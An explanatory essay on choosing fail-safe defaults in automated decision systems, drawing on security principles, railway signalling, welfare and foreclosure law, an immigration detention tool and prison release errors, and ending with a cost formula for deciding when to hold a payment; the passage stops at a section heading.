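# Fail-safe defaults in automated decision systems: when to hold an action and when to let it proceed

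## What a fail-safe default is

A fail-safe default is the state a system enters when it cannot work normally, which its designers chose in advance because it does the least harm. Railway engineers built signals this way long before computer scientists described the idea for software. It now matters for automated decision systems, such as software that pays benefits, moves money, ends tenancies or recommends that a court detain someone, because all of them will sometimes lack what they need to decide a case. The system can then hold the action until somebody checks it, or let it proceed and leave people to correct mistakes afterwards.

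Suppose a benefit agency is due to pay a tenant £400 this morning. Before releasing the money, its software checks another department's database to see whether she still qualifies, but the database does not respond in time. The missing response doesn't make her any more or less likely to qualify. The payment run closes in an hour, so the software must either release the money or hold it.

| | The tenant qualifies | The tenant does not qualify |
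|---|---|---|
| The software holds the payment | She misses her rent and has to find out why. The agency keeps, for now, money it owes. | The agency keeps its money. She loses nothing she had a right to. |
| The software pays | She gets her money, and probably nobody notices that the check failed. | The agency is £400 short until it recovers the money. She has a debt, perhaps without knowing it. |

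The agency sets the default and is the first to lose money from a mistaken payment, but the tenant is the first to suffer from a mistaken hold.

### The terms

The default is what the system does unless someone or something decides otherwise. Holding an action means stopping it before it takes effect, pending a check. A wrong hold stops an action that should have gone ahead, such as a payment to a tenant who qualifies for it. A wrong approval lets through an action that the system should have stopped, such as a payment to a tenant who does not qualify. A system fails closed if it blocks the action when it cannot complete a check, and fails open if it lets the action through. The safe state is the one that does the least serious and least lasting harm if the system stays in it for a while, and it is not necessarily the closed state.

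"Closed" and "open" describe what happens to the action, so their effect on a person depends on which action the check controls. Suppose the agency pays the tenant automatically and runs the eligibility check only before suspending her payments. A suspension is an adverse action, one that takes something from a person, as a debt, an eviction or a detention also does. If the database stops responding, a system that fails closed blocks the suspension and she still gets her rent money, while one that fails open suspends her even though the check never finished. If the check came before payment instead, failing closed would leave her without rent money, so an auditor needs to know which action a fail-closed system blocks.

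Three different events can leave a system reaching for its default:

- An uncertain judgment. All the data arrived and the check ran, but the evidence leaves the answer in doubt. Two adults share the tenant's address, say, and the rules turn on whether they are a couple.
- Missing information. The database answers, but the field for her current employer is blank.
- A broken component. The database does not answer at all, as in the example above.

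An uncertain judgment, a blank field and a database outage call for different responses. An uncertain judgment suits deferral, which means passing the case to a human or another decision-maker. If a field is blank, somebody needs to find the missing information, often by asking the tenant. If the database is down, a reviewer can do little because she would see the same empty screen, so the sensible response is to fix the database and run the check again. Uncertain cases tend to arrive a few at a time, while an outage can affect every payment in the run within minutes. If an agency records all three as "check failed", it will send caseworkers problems that engineers need to fix.

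### Permission as the default

The phrase "fail-safe defaults" entered computer security in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They were concerned that one user could read or alter another's files, and advised designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". They credited the suggestion to E. Glaser in 1965, though not necessarily as its inventor. A footnote in the paper, reproduced in Levchenko's lecture slides *Principles* (2017), explains that when an idea came from another field, they named the person who first noticed its use in computer protection rather than its inventor.

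In practice, the principle is a choice between keeping a list of people who may open a file and refusing everyone else, and keeping a list of people who may not and admitting everyone else. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred the first for two reasons. In a large system, designers will give some files too little thought, and it is safer to keep those files shut. A mistaken refusal is also safe, they wrote, "since it will be quickly detected", while a mistaken permission may go unnoticed. If an administrator leaves a clerk off the list of permitted users, the clerk cannot open the file and presumably complains. If the administrator leaves a dismissed employee off the list of banned users, the former employee can still open the file, and nothing in a normal day's work reveals the mistake.

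Saltzer and Schroeder recognized that refusal can cause harm. Their classification of security violations includes "unauthorized denial of use", in which an intruder prevents a legitimate user from accessing information. They also warned that their design principles were not absolute rules, and that a breach of one was a sign of possible trouble that the designer should investigate.

Later practice lost some of that caution. In a review of the eight principles, Smith (2012) observed that people who work mainly on access control have recast fail-safe defaults as "deny by default". He used that label in his own textbook, but the original wording also fits safety and control systems. His example is the back door of a shop, which has a different safe default for each side. It stays locked to keep thieves out, but a panic lock lets anyone inside push it open in an emergency.

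Security catalogues mostly consider threats from outside. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public list of software and hardware weaknesses, treats failing open as a weakness in itself. MITRE attributes it to designers who want a product to "fail functional", or keep running, to save on administration and support, when it ought to fail safe. One of its examples is a network switch, a device that sends each message only to the machine it is meant for. If an attacker floods the switch's address table, the switch may start sending every message to every machine, including an eavesdropper's, and users have no reason to check because everything still works. MITRE is plainly right about a switch under attack, but the same judgment applies to a benefit system only if the worst outcome there is also releasing something that should have been held back.

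Even in computing, refusing by default is not always workable. Ruohonen (2024) gives the example of web browsers in *SoK*, a review of 148 papers on safe and secure defaults. Browsers block sites on a list of dangerous ones and allow the rest, because no one could list the billions of legitimate sites.

### What a railway signal does when the power fails

Engineers of physical systems first identified which condition of the machinery was safe, then arranged the parts so that faults would lead to it. Hadaway's *Fail Safe* (1967), a paper he read to fellow signal engineers, defined "fail-safe" as a quality of design that provides safety for traffic under failure conditions.

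His main example is the track circuit. A current runs through the two rails of a section of line and through a relay, an electrically operated switch. While the current flows, it holds up the moving part of the relay and the signal can show green. When a train enters the section, its wheels connect the rails and divert the current from the relay, so the moving part drops under its own weight and the signal turns red. A broken wire or a lost power supply also cuts off the current and makes the relay drop. According to arc42's *Fail Safe Defaults*, safety engineers call this kind of arrangement "de-energize-to-safe". If the lamp itself loses power, the signal goes dark. Rail Engineer explains that drivers may pass a signal only if it shows green or yellow, so they must also stop at a dark one.

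Hadaway then drew the circuit as a designer who cared only about saving electricity might, with current flowing only when the signal has to show red. A single broken wire in this circuit produces a false green, so he considered the design quite impracticable. It did have one advantage: stray current leaking in from a neighbouring wire turns the signal red, whereas in the standard circuit it can cause a false green. No arrangement was safe against both faults. Signal engineers chose the default that protected against the more common one, the broken wire, and kept stray current out with better cables, installation and maintenance. Similarly, a gate that fails closed on the tenant's payment protects the agency when the database doesn't respond, but not when it promptly returns the wrong answer.

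Stopping is a good default for trains because a stationary train can usually wait, although its passengers will be late. Network Rail's *Track circuits explained* (2019) describes what happens when a track circuit fails. The faulty circuit normally acts as if a train were present, so trains stop at a red signal. The stoppage also prompts technicians to go out and repair the fault, and staff can usually keep some services moving by signalling them manually at reduced speed.

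### Massacci's objection

In 2019 Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, asked what has to be true for refusal to be safe. He rebuilt the reasoning of 1975 as a short argument:

1. "Denied access" is a safe state.
2. In a system that works by permission, a user whose request fails is back in the state of denied access.
3. So the system fails safely.

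The argument is valid, so its soundness depends on the first line. Massacci held that this line was true in 1975 because of an assumption nobody needed to state, that people use the system to get information. In his example, a user called Alice is reading some data and asks for more. If the request fails, whether for a good reason or through a fault, she gets no new data but can still read what she could read before.

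Software now also runs heaters, cars and aircraft, whose users often request control, typically to override something the machine is already doing. If the request fails, the system defaults to "deny control" and the machine carries on. The software is still in an orderly state, but the person in the building or cockpit may have no way to stop what is going wrong. Massacci asks whether denied control is a safe state, and sometimes it is not.

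He offered two cases. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta in 2016, a flood of hostile internet traffic cut off the controllers that ran the heating in at least two buildings. The controllers restarted each time they found no connection, so the heating never worked, according to Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter*. Temperatures at that time of year were below freezing. Massacci writes of a freezing week, whereas Nextgov's *Cyberattack Leaves Finnish Apartment Dwellers in the Cold* (2016) dates the loss of heat to 3 to 4 November. The facilities company restored the heating by switching the systems to manual and moving them behind firewalls. The case shows that restarting, a harmless fallback for most computers, is dangerous for a heated building in winter. It doesn't involve a refused request for permission, but Massacci then adds a refusal by imagining heater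 software that also rejects manual control.

His second case is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019. Relying on the preliminary accident report, he describes how the pilots tried to take control from the anti-stall software, which was acting on faulty sensor readings, and how the software forced the nose down nine seconds later. He uses permission and denial as an analogy, but his point doesn't depend on it. An aircraft cannot halt in the air while someone investigates, so it has no equivalent of the red signal.

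This does not make "allow" the right default. Massacci imagines a remote pilot taking over an aircraft in trouble by satellite, but adds that the same link must not let a terrorist crash it. He also notes that an American government catalogue of security measures includes an instruction for organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed, but no guidance on how. By his argument, denial is a safe default if it leaves the person no worse off.

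Refusing access to information can cause harm, just as stopping a machine can. Ruohonen cites work from healthcare in which staff must sometimes get around access controls to save a patient's life. A doctor who cannot open a record is in Alice's position, having lost nothing she could read before, but her patient may come to harm while the record stays closed. The test therefore has to cover everyone the refusal affects, for as long as the refusal lasts.

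Stopping a benefit payment is like stopping the heater, because the tenant already lives on that money and her rent and food bills keep arriving without it. The Child Benefit suspensions by HMRC, the British tax authority, were holds of this kind. A first-time claimant is more like Alice, because a hold leaves him with whatever he had the day before. If he had nothing, though, his position gets worse each week, and a hold that was tolerable for two days may be serious after a month. A large one-off transfer between two solvent companies can often wait a day with little harm. No single default is safe for all payments.

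### Whether anyone notices a wrong refusal

Saltzer and Schroeder's second reason, that mistaken refusals come to light quickly, is separate from Massacci's point and needs its own test. If it held for benefits, a wrong hold would at least be short. They argued for it without giving figures. Ruohonen later found that the literature on secure defaults mostly lacks empirical research and that many of its assumptions, especially about human behaviour, are close to folklore.

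The reasoning suits the shared computers they had in mind. A user who cannot open his own file sees the refusal at once and knows it is a mistake. He probably knows who runs the machine, and that person can fix the list the same day.

Each of those steps can fail for the tenant. She may learn of the hold only when her rent payment bounces. If the notice gives no reason, she cannot tell a fault from a rule she has not heard of, and she may assume that the agency is right. If she does think the hold is a mistake, she needs to reach someone by telephone who can release the money or report a fault. Then someone has to recognise that her complaint and two hundred others have the same cause. If any of these steps fails, the mistaken hold stays in place and the agency remains unaware of it.

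Hadaway had seen a version of this in cables. He argued that a fault that blows a fuse "makes itself evident", and although it delays trains, staff have to deal with it before something worse happens. When a fault is intermittent, maintenance staff may be tempted to conclude that it has cleared itself. A railway can detect a failed track circuit from the trains stopped at red signals, without relying on passengers to report it. When an agency wrongly holds a benefit, it sees no such queue, and its accounts show the hold as unspent money, just as they would for a correct hold.

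Wrong approvals can go unreported just as easily, since a person who receives money in error may not know it or may prefer not to mention it. The 1975 argument for refusal, that wrong refusals are easier to notice than wrong approvals, is therefore weaker for benefits, and it may not hold at all where complaining is hard. A low number of complaints is weak evidence that an agency's holds are correct, especially where the people affected have the least money and help.

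## Choosing the safe state for each action

No single default suits every payment, let alone every action, so designers have to choose one for each action. They can do most of this work with a list of the actions and some knowledge of how people live, before they try to estimate how serious each error would be.

1. List every action the system can take. Include results that follow when the software does nothing, such as an award that ends because nobody renewed it, or a prisoner who stays in his cell because nobody processed his release.
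2. Mark whether the action gives the person something, continues something she already has, or takes something away. Compare her position before and after, and ignore how the software labels the step. If a monthly benefit fails to arrive, the tenant has lost money even if the computer logged no decision.
3. Ask who bears each error. A wrong hold and a wrong approval usually fall on different people, and often only one of them has a say in the design.
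4. Ask how fast the harm grows for the person least able to wait, such as a parent with no savings.
5. Ask whether anyone can undo the harm. An agency can pay arrears later, but it can seldom get back a home that a lender has sold, and nobody can return a week in a cell.
6. Name the safe state in words a programmer could build from, and say how long it stays safe. "Keep paying last month's amount for up to two months" is usable, while "fail safe" is not.

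The second step causes the most trouble because agencies use "hold" loosely. A caseworker who places a "payment hold" on the tenant's account stops money the tenant already relies on, which in effect lets a suspension go ahead. An auditor can avoid the confusion by writing down what will happen to the person's bank account, home or freedom.

| Action | Effect on the person | If the system wrongly holds it | If it wrongly goes ahead | Safe state while a check is open |
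|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the next instalment of a benefit | Continues | She misses rent and meals within days | The agency loses an instalment, perhaps for good | Pay the last agreed amount, for a fixed number of instalments |
| End the benefit | Takes away | The agency pays for longer than it should | She loses the income she lives on | Keep paying until someone decides |
| Send a large one-off refund to a new bank account | Gives | A solvent customer waits | A thief may have the money | Hold briefly and contact the customer |
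| Sell a home after missed mortgage payments | Takes away | The lender waits and the arrears grow | The household loses its home | No sale until someone has decided any request for help |
| Detain a person while a case is pending | Takes away | A dangerous person, or one who will not return, stays free | An innocuous person loses days of freedom | Liberty, with conditions if needed, unless evidence about that person supports detention |
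| Release a prisoner on the due date | Gives back | He serves time that no court ordered | Someone who should be in custody is at large | Release on the date, with the checks finished beforehand |

The first two rows have the same safe state, but the payment check has to fail open (the payment proceeds) and the termination check has to fail closed (the termination is held). A single rule for all failed checks will be wrong for one of them.

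These are starting judgments, and particular facts can overturn them. If the agency has good evidence that a thief has redirected the tenant's payments to his own account, continuing to pay that account doesn't help her, and stopping all payment leaves her just as badly off. The safe state is then to pay her by another route. Designers who consider only failing open or failing closed tend to miss such options.

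### Stopping a benefit before the hearing

The U.S. Supreme Court considered much the same questions in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New Yorkers on public assistance complained that officials had cut off their payments, or were about to, without first giving them a hearing. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his aid for refusing drug counselling, although he said he did not use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint.

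By the time the case reached the Court, New York City had introduced a review before aid could be ended. A caseworker with doubts had to discuss them with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree before the city sent a letter proposing to end the aid. The recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to look at the file, and could send a written statement. If that official agreed with the caseworker, payments stopped at once. The recipient could get a full hearing with witnesses afterwards, and the agency would pay everything it owed if she won.

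The city's default was therefore to stop paying and correct mistakes later. The Court rejected this default for welfare, ruling that a recipient who contests a termination must be able to speak to the decision-maker and question adverse witnesses before the money stops. Its main reason was that the harm comes quickly, since stopping aid during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court added that someone busy finding food is less able to challenge a bureaucracy, which makes a wrong termination less likely to be corrected.

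*The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits*, a 1969 comment in the Michigan Law Review, describes how New York ended a woman's benefits after her landlady wrongly told officials that her husband visited every night. She waited four months for a hearing. Meanwhile, she and her four small children were evicted for unpaid rent and moved in with her sister, who had nine children, and the woman's children lost weight and fell ill. Back pay would have covered the missing benefits but would not have undone the eviction. State rules required a hearing within ten working days and a decision within twelve more, but counsel conceded before the Supreme Court that officials did not meet those deadlines.

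The Court accepted that government may sometimes act before hearing people, citing earlier cases in which officials had seized spoiled food or mislabelled vitamins and held the hearing later. The procedure above leads to the same result for spoiled food. Strangers may be poisoned within hours if officials wait, whereas a trader whose sound food is seized by mistake loses stock that money can replace.

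### Money the state will not get back

New York had serious reasons for stopping payments before a hearing. Prompt termination protects public funds once officials have reason to think a person no longer qualifies. Most people don't challenge a termination, so holding hearings in advance would take more staff time than holding them afterward. The U.S. Supreme Court also accepted that the state would probably never recover benefits paid to ineligible people while they waited for a hearing, because they would have nothing the state could collect.

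That last concession means that neither error is fully reversible. Back pay does not undo an eviction, and the state cannot recover an overpayment from a person with no assets, even if it wins a court judgment. The majority gave more weight to the eviction. It also noted that the state can reduce its loss by holding hearings quickly, which the recipient cannot do.

Justice Black dissented, finding it absurd that the government should go on paying money that it "never has owed, and never could owe", including to people who had lied to get it. He also objected that judges were weighing interests that the Constitution leaves to legislators. His most useful point for a designer was that if officials cannot easily take people off the rolls, they will investigate longer before putting anyone on, leaving eligible applicants destitute in the meantime. A protective default for one action can lead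 an agency to adopt a harsher default for another, so an audit should examine how long new claims take as well as how terminations work.

The majority still has the better argument in welfare cases. The state's loss in a single case is limited to the benefits it pays during the delay, and that loss is spread over every taxpayer, while a recipient whose benefits are wrongly stopped has to absorb the loss within one household budget. But the Court gave no figures for how many terminations were mistaken or how much delay would cost, and the balance could differ for a programme in which nearly every termination was right and each payment was large.

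### The three factors of *Mathews v. Eldridge*

Six years later the U.S. Supreme Court turned this weighing into a test. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it set out three things to consider before deciding what procedure a person is due:

- the private interest that the official action will affect;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk;
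- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the extra safeguard would take.

The first factor covers who suffers from a wrong termination and how badly. The second, which the six steps leave out, is whether the proposed check would catch enough mistakes to be worth having. An extra hearing adds little if officials already make few errors, or if the hearing officer would see the same file and reach the same view. The next section turns these considerations into a cost formula.

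The Court applied the test to Social Security disability payments and decided that the government could stop them without first holding a hearing. It reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on poverty, so the typical recipient might have other income or could apply for welfare. It also thought that medical reports settle most disability cases, so live testimony would add less than in a dispute over who lives with whom. A recipient who later won was entitled to full back payment, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry on *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

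The Court's reasoning is weakest where it relies on the typical recipient. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that after George Eldridge's benefits stopped, a lender foreclosed on his home and creditors repossessed the family's furniture, so he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. The Court was setting a rule for a whole programme and could not tailor it to each household. Software can do so if the agency already knows that a recipient has no other income, and a designer should hesitate to copy a rule based on averages when the facts about the individual are on file.

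### Continuing benefits during an appeal

A simpler way to protect people is to keep paying them until the appeal ends. The U.S. Supreme Court said in a footnote to *Goldberg* that a state that continued benefits until the full hearing would not need a preliminary hearing. Federal officials had already written a regulation, due to take effect in July 1970, requiring states to do this for the main family assistance programme. In 1983 Congress also let many disability recipients keep their payments while they appealed a finding that they had recovered, which reduced the effect of *Mathews* but left its reasoning unchanged.

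How well continued payment protects a recipient usually depends on two further defaults. The recipient normally has to appeal, or ask for the payments to continue, within a short period after the notice. If she does nothing, the termination goes ahead, even if she never opened the letter. If she loses the appeal, the agency may treat the payments as a debt, so a recipient who doubts her chances may give up money she needs even if she is in the right. The designer has to decide what happens when a recipient doesn't respond and who bears the loss if the agency was correct. An agency that continues payments automatically and forgives overpayments received in good faith protects people more fully, at greater public expense.

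### Automating only favourable decisions

Scotland's benefits system applies the distinction between giving and taking away earlier, when it decides which cases a computer may settle. According to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*, the government uses fully automated decisions only where the outcome is favourable to the applicant. For Scottish Child Payment, a benefit for low-income families, the computer makes the award if the family meets the criteria. Otherwise, it passes the case to a case worker, who assesses it by hand.

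The same rule works when Scotland takes over disability cases from the British government's Department for Work and Pensions. If a person's details match the records, the computer makes the new award; if not, perhaps because of a misspelt name, a case worker looks into it. A typing error takes up staff time and causes some delay, but it does not by itself end anyone's support.

The Best Start Grant payments for young children show one of the rule's gaps. The computer first checks whether the family already receives Scottish Child Payment. If it does not, according to mygov.scot, the system takes no further action and the parents have to apply themselves. An eligible family that never claimed Scottish Child Payment therefore gets no automatic grant and no refusal it could challenge, so formally nothing unfavourable has happened. This is why the first step of the procedure includes the results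 of doing nothing.

The second gap in the Scottish rule is that it passes a doubtful claim to a human without settling what the claimant lives on until the decision. If the case workers have a two-month backlog, a first-time claimant goes two months without money, just as he would if the computer had refused him and he had appealed. The rule needs a second one, such as an interim payment or a deadline, before it amounts to a safe state.

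It can also be hard to tell whether a decision is favourable. An automatic award at a lower rate than the claimant expected is partly a refusal. An automatic award to someone who does not qualify is welcome at first, but if the system approves instantly and audits much later, that person may owe money they have already spent in good faith. The agency should therefore decide at the outset whether it will ask for money back when the mistake was its own.

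The *Automated Decision-Making Standard* of New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which the ministry reviewed in 2026, does not limit automation to favourable outcomes. It requires staff to assess accuracy in advance so that, as far as possible, automation does not deny clients their correct entitlement. It also gives people a way to challenge a decision with someone who has the power to correct it. Where staff cannot sufficiently reduce bias, a person must be substantially involved. This approach is more flexible than Scotland's, since a computer can refuse an application that plainly fails on age or residence without adding to a queue. But it relies on officials correctly predicting the system's errors before launch and on people appealing afterwards. The Scottish limit protects applicants even when the officials' prediction was wrong. For benefits that people need to live on, that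 protection seems worth the extra casework.

### Holding a foreclosure

A borrower may be in arrears for a year and still have her home, but once it is sold in foreclosure, she has almost no way to get it back. The safe state is therefore to delay the sale, and American law has made that the default for many borrowers.

Under 12 CFR 1024.41, a federal mortgage rule that took effect in January 2014, a company that collects mortgage payments generally cannot begin foreclosure until the borrower is more than 120 days behind. If the borrower submits a complete application for help, such as lower payments, more than 37 days before a scheduled sale, the company may not seek a foreclosure judgment or conduct the sale while the application is pending. This pause ends if the company denies the application and any appeal is over, if the borrower rejects the company's offer, or if she breaks an agreement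 with the company. Before the rule, one department of a company often assessed a borrower for help while another arranged the sale of her house.

The lender's objection resembles New York's. Each month of delay adds unpaid interest, and a borrower with no prospect of paying could apply repeatedly to put off the sale. The rule deals with repeat applications by generally requiring only one full review, unless the borrower has caught up on her payments since the last one. The borrower must also submit a complete application to be protected against a sale, so a missing payslip can leave her with less protection than she thinks. A designer who copies this model should have the software list exactly what is missing while people still have time to send it.

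A hold protects people only if the decision that ends it is right. The American bank Wells Fargo used software to determine whether struggling mortgage borrowers qualified for a loan modification, a change to the terms that makes payments affordable. The software overstated attorneys' fees on some accounts, which made some eligible borrowers appear ineligible. In August 2018 the bank reported that it had wrongly denied or failed to offer a modification to about 625 customers and had completed foreclosures on about 400 of them. In November, a wider review raised those figures to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures. The affected accounts had been in foreclosure at some point between March 2010 and April 2018.

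Roughly five in eight of the customers wrongly refused help lost their homes. Some might have fallen behind on the new payments and lost the house later anyway, but the case exposes a flaw in any hold that depends on a single calculation. Nothing was missing and no component failed, so nothing prompted a second look at the software's clear answer, which released the hold. The federal rule was in force for part of the period, but a wrong refusal satisfied it as well as a correct one once the borrower's chance to appeal had passed. When the next step is irreversible, the agency or lender should have someone recalculate a refusal by a separate method before the sale, because rerunning the same program will produce the same inflated fees.

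In its August report, Wells Fargo said it had set aside $8 million to compensate customers, about $12,800 for each of the 625 identified by then. That may cover moving costs and some lost equity, but it does not give someone back a particular house or a child's place at the local school. This is why the fifth step is to ask whether the harm can be undone, not just whether it can be compensated.

### A tool that stopped recommending release

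Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains migrants, uses a computer program that recommends whether to detain each person it arrests. The Department of Homeland Security adopted the program, called the Risk Classification Assessment, in 2012. According to *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022), the department meant to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might flee or pose a danger. An officer enters information about the person, the program recommends an outcome, and the officer accepts or overrides it. Evans and Koulish, the first outsiders to obtain the algorithm, write in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that ICE detains more than 350,000 people a year.

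The program rarely recommended release from the start. Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018) reports that it did so in 0.6% of cases between July 2012 and December 2013, about 1,500 out of more than 200,000, and that officials often overrode even those recommendations. In 2017 the department removed the option to recommend release. In a statement quoted in the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, it attributed the change to an executive order by President Trump that called for an end to releasing migrants after arrest. The New York Civil Liberties Union explains, on a page about its freedom-of-information request to the agency, that officers now have to override the program by hand to release someone.

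According to the February 2020 complaint in *Velesaca*, a class action against ICE's New York office, the office released about 47% of the people it rated as low risk from 2013 to June 2017, but only about 3% from then until September 2019. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of data obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, likewise found that officers in the New York area subjected low-risk immigrants to blanket detention.

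The 0.6% covers the program's recommendations for people of every risk level across the country, while the 47% covers what officers in one city did with low-risk people. Before 2017, officers seem to have released many people by their own choice, with or without the program's support. Deleting a recommendation that the program seldom made is therefore unlikely to have caused the whole fall. The executive order also changed what managers expected, and according to a court filing published by the NYCLU (2020), the altered tool classed significantly more people as risks. That makes the 3% more striking, because the people it still rated as low risk should have been the easiest to release.

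However much the change was to blame, it shows how a recommendation can work as a default. Before the change, a tired officer who clicked "accept" would occasionally have released someone. Afterwards, clicking "accept" always meant detention, and officers had to explain only a decision to release. An adverse action should take more effort than the alternative, so an officer who wants to detain someone should have to enter a reason specific to that person.

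The courts found this hard to correct. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the New York office in March 2020. The plaintiffs returned to court that December. They said an ICE official had testified that the agency had not identified or changed any substantive policy in response, and that it was still using the altered tool. The ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* gives the same account, which is the plaintiffs' side. The dispute has since shifted from the software to the statute. In September 2025 the Board of Immigration Appeals, the government's appeal body, ruled in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado* that immigration judges have no power to grant bond to people who entered the country without inspection. Federal judges have disagreed about whether the ruling is correct. Where officials apply it, detention is the default by law, so restoring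 the program's "release" option would make little difference.

### Prisoners released by mistake

A detention system can also make the opposite error and release someone it should hold. On 24 October 2025, staff at Chelmsford prison in England were supposed to hand over Hadush Kebatu for deportation but released him instead. He was serving a sentence for sexual offences against a 14-year-old girl and a woman. Owens (2026) met the girl's father and reported in *Independent Review into Releases in Error* that the news had traumatised the family again. Errors like this harm victims and the public, who have no part in the decision.

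Such releases used to be few. The House of Commons Library's *Prisoners released in error* reports between 31 and 72 a year in England and Wales from 2006 to March 2022, then 81, 115 and 262 in the next three years. The prison and probation service, HMPPS (2026), revised the last figure to 312 in its July 2026 annual digest. It counted 192 for the year to March 2026. The fair comparison is with the 258 it had recorded at the same stage a year earlier, so the fall is 26%.

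Recent figures look better than they are because staff often learn of a mistaken release only when the person is arrested again or returns to custody for some other reason. The UK government's *Releases in Error from 1 April 2025 to 31 October 2025* (2025) counted 91 cases, and its *Releases in Error from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026* (2026) raised the count for those same months to 129. If the count of 192 rises by the same proportion as the previous year's did, it will reach about 232, which would still be a clear improvement on 312.

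After Kebatu's release, ministers ordered more checks. *Enhanced prison checks to be introduced after sex offender mistakenly freed*, a Sky News report carried by Vibe 107.6, describes five pages of new instructions and a duty governor personally responsible for making sure staff follow them. These checks hold back releases, so they probably prevent some mistakes and delay some people who should be free. The government publishes counts of mistaken releases. Asked in December 2025 how many prisoners had been kept in custody past their lawful release date, the minister Richards (2025) answered in *Prison Sentences* that the data came from internal records, was not centrally collected and did not meet the standard for publication. Nobody outside the ministry can therefore say how much delay the new checks have caused.

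The partial evidence suggests that late release was already the more common error. At Owens's urging, officials checked the files for a random sample of 386 releases from early 2024 and early 2025. They found that prisons had released two people early, by two days and five days, and 14 people late after detaining them unlawfully, half of them for one day and one for 12 days. Owens warned that the sample was too small and too uncertain to support firm conclusions about undetected early releases, and it predates the new checks. But it is the only known attempt to look for both errors in the same files.

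Other counts of late release are clearly incomplete. The Prisoners' Advice Service's *Growing number of prisoners held beyond their release dates* counts 74 people in twelve months, who received £626,605 in compensation, but the same charity mentions 130 at Pentonville prison in London alone. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Many prisoners at Pentonville illegally imprisoned beyond their release date* found that a backlog in calculating sentences there led staff to release some prisoners early and keep many more too long. Adding signatures to the release form does not reduce such a backlog and may lengthen it.

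Comparing errors requires weighing their harm as well as counting them. A prisoner released two days early under probation supervision may do no harm, while a dangerous prisoner released months early may do a great deal. Owens classed an early release as administrative if the person left less than two weeks early and remained under normal supervision. She classed it as substantive if the person left much earlier, lacked supervision because they had been awaiting trial or sentence, or went on to offend. Of the 35 cases she examined closely, 80% were substantive, but she chose those cases for review, so the share among all mistaken releases may be lower. A system could still use her distinction before release, sending prisoners with several overlapping sentences for a fuller check than those with a single short sentence and a certain release date.

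English law restricts what a prison may do while it checks a prisoner's sentence. In *Gambrah v Director of HMP Thameside* (Hill, 2026), a High Court judge described the case of an 18-year-old whose sentence, passed at about 4.40 pm on Friday 20 February 2026, entitled him to immediate release. The sentencing court emailed the paperwork to the prison at 7.40 that evening. The custody staff had gone home, and the private company running the prison had a contract that provided no weekend cover. On Monday a manager noticed that the teenager had received a type of sentence normally reserved for children, and began asking whether it was correct. It was, because he had been under 18 when the proceedings began. His solicitors sent several emails and got no answer. The prison released him on Thursday afternoon, after they had gone to court, and agreed to pay him £5,000 in damages.

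The manager paused when something looked odd, as a cautious designer might want, but Hill found the detention unlawful. She relied on *Niagui*, a 2022 ruling in which another judge held that the need to complete pre-release checks "is not a lawful ground for detention". Once a court has ordered release, the prison has to show that it has authority to keep the person. It may take the short time needed to process him in an orderly way, but it may not keep him overnight to finish its checks.

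For a prison, then, "continue to hold this person after his release date" belongs on the list of actions that take something away, even though it happens without anyone doing anything. Staff can still protect the public by searching for other warrants and settling doubts about the sentence before the hearing or the release date, when the prisoner is lawfully in custody and the checks don't delay his release. They can also make late checks faster. The UK government's *Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors* reports that a new courts helpline, which lets prisons verify warrants quickly, dealt with more than 1,000 urgent queries in its first months. A telephone call that settles a warrant in twenty minutes reduces the risk of both wrongful release and wrongful detention, whereas another signature at the gate reduces the risk of wrongful release but may increase the risk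 of wrongful detention.

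## Pricing a wrong hold against a wrong approval

A benefit payment should usually go ahead while a check is open, but strong enough evidence of a mistake can justify holding even money that someone lives on. To decide how strong the evidence must be, a designer can put a price on each error and compare the two. The comparison needs five quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the payment is wrong;
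- *L*, the amount of the payment;
- *r*, the share of a wrong payment that the agency can recover later;
- *c*, the cost of reviewing the case;
- *D*, the harm that the delay does to someone who is entitled to the money.

### The rule

If the system pays without a check, the agency loses money only when the payment is wrong, and then only the part it cannot recover. Its expected loss is p·L·(1 − r). If the system holds the payment for a reviewer who always reaches the right answer, no wrong payment goes out. But the agency pays for the review every time, and a rightful recipient suffers the delay, so the expected cost is c + (1 − p)·D. The system should therefore hold the payment when

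p·L·(1 − r) > c + (1 − p)·D

Solving for p gives the threshold, the probability of error at which the system switches from paying to holding:

threshold = (c + D) ÷ (L·(1 − r) + D)

If the agency recovers a quarter of what it wrongly pays, wrongly paying the tenant's £400 costs it £300. A review costs £20, and a delay of a day or two does the tenant £50 of harm, so the threshold is 70 ÷ 350, or 20%. If the hold would last three weeks and do £500 of harm, the threshold rises to 65%. For a recipient who wouldn't notice the delay, it falls to just under 7%.

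How much of a wrong payment the agency can recover matters as much as how likely the payment is to be wrong. If the agency could recover 95%, it would lose only £20 on a wrong payment, the same as the cost of a review, so no hold would be worth making. An agency that caps or recovers its losses can therefore hold fewer payments.

The formula treats a pound lost by the agency as equal to a pound's worth of harm to the tenant, which is a political choice. The majority in *Goldberg* gave the recipient's harm more weight than the state's loss, while Justice Black would have given it less. A designer can represent either view by multiplying D by a weight, and should record the weight where an auditor can find it.

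### Chow's reject option

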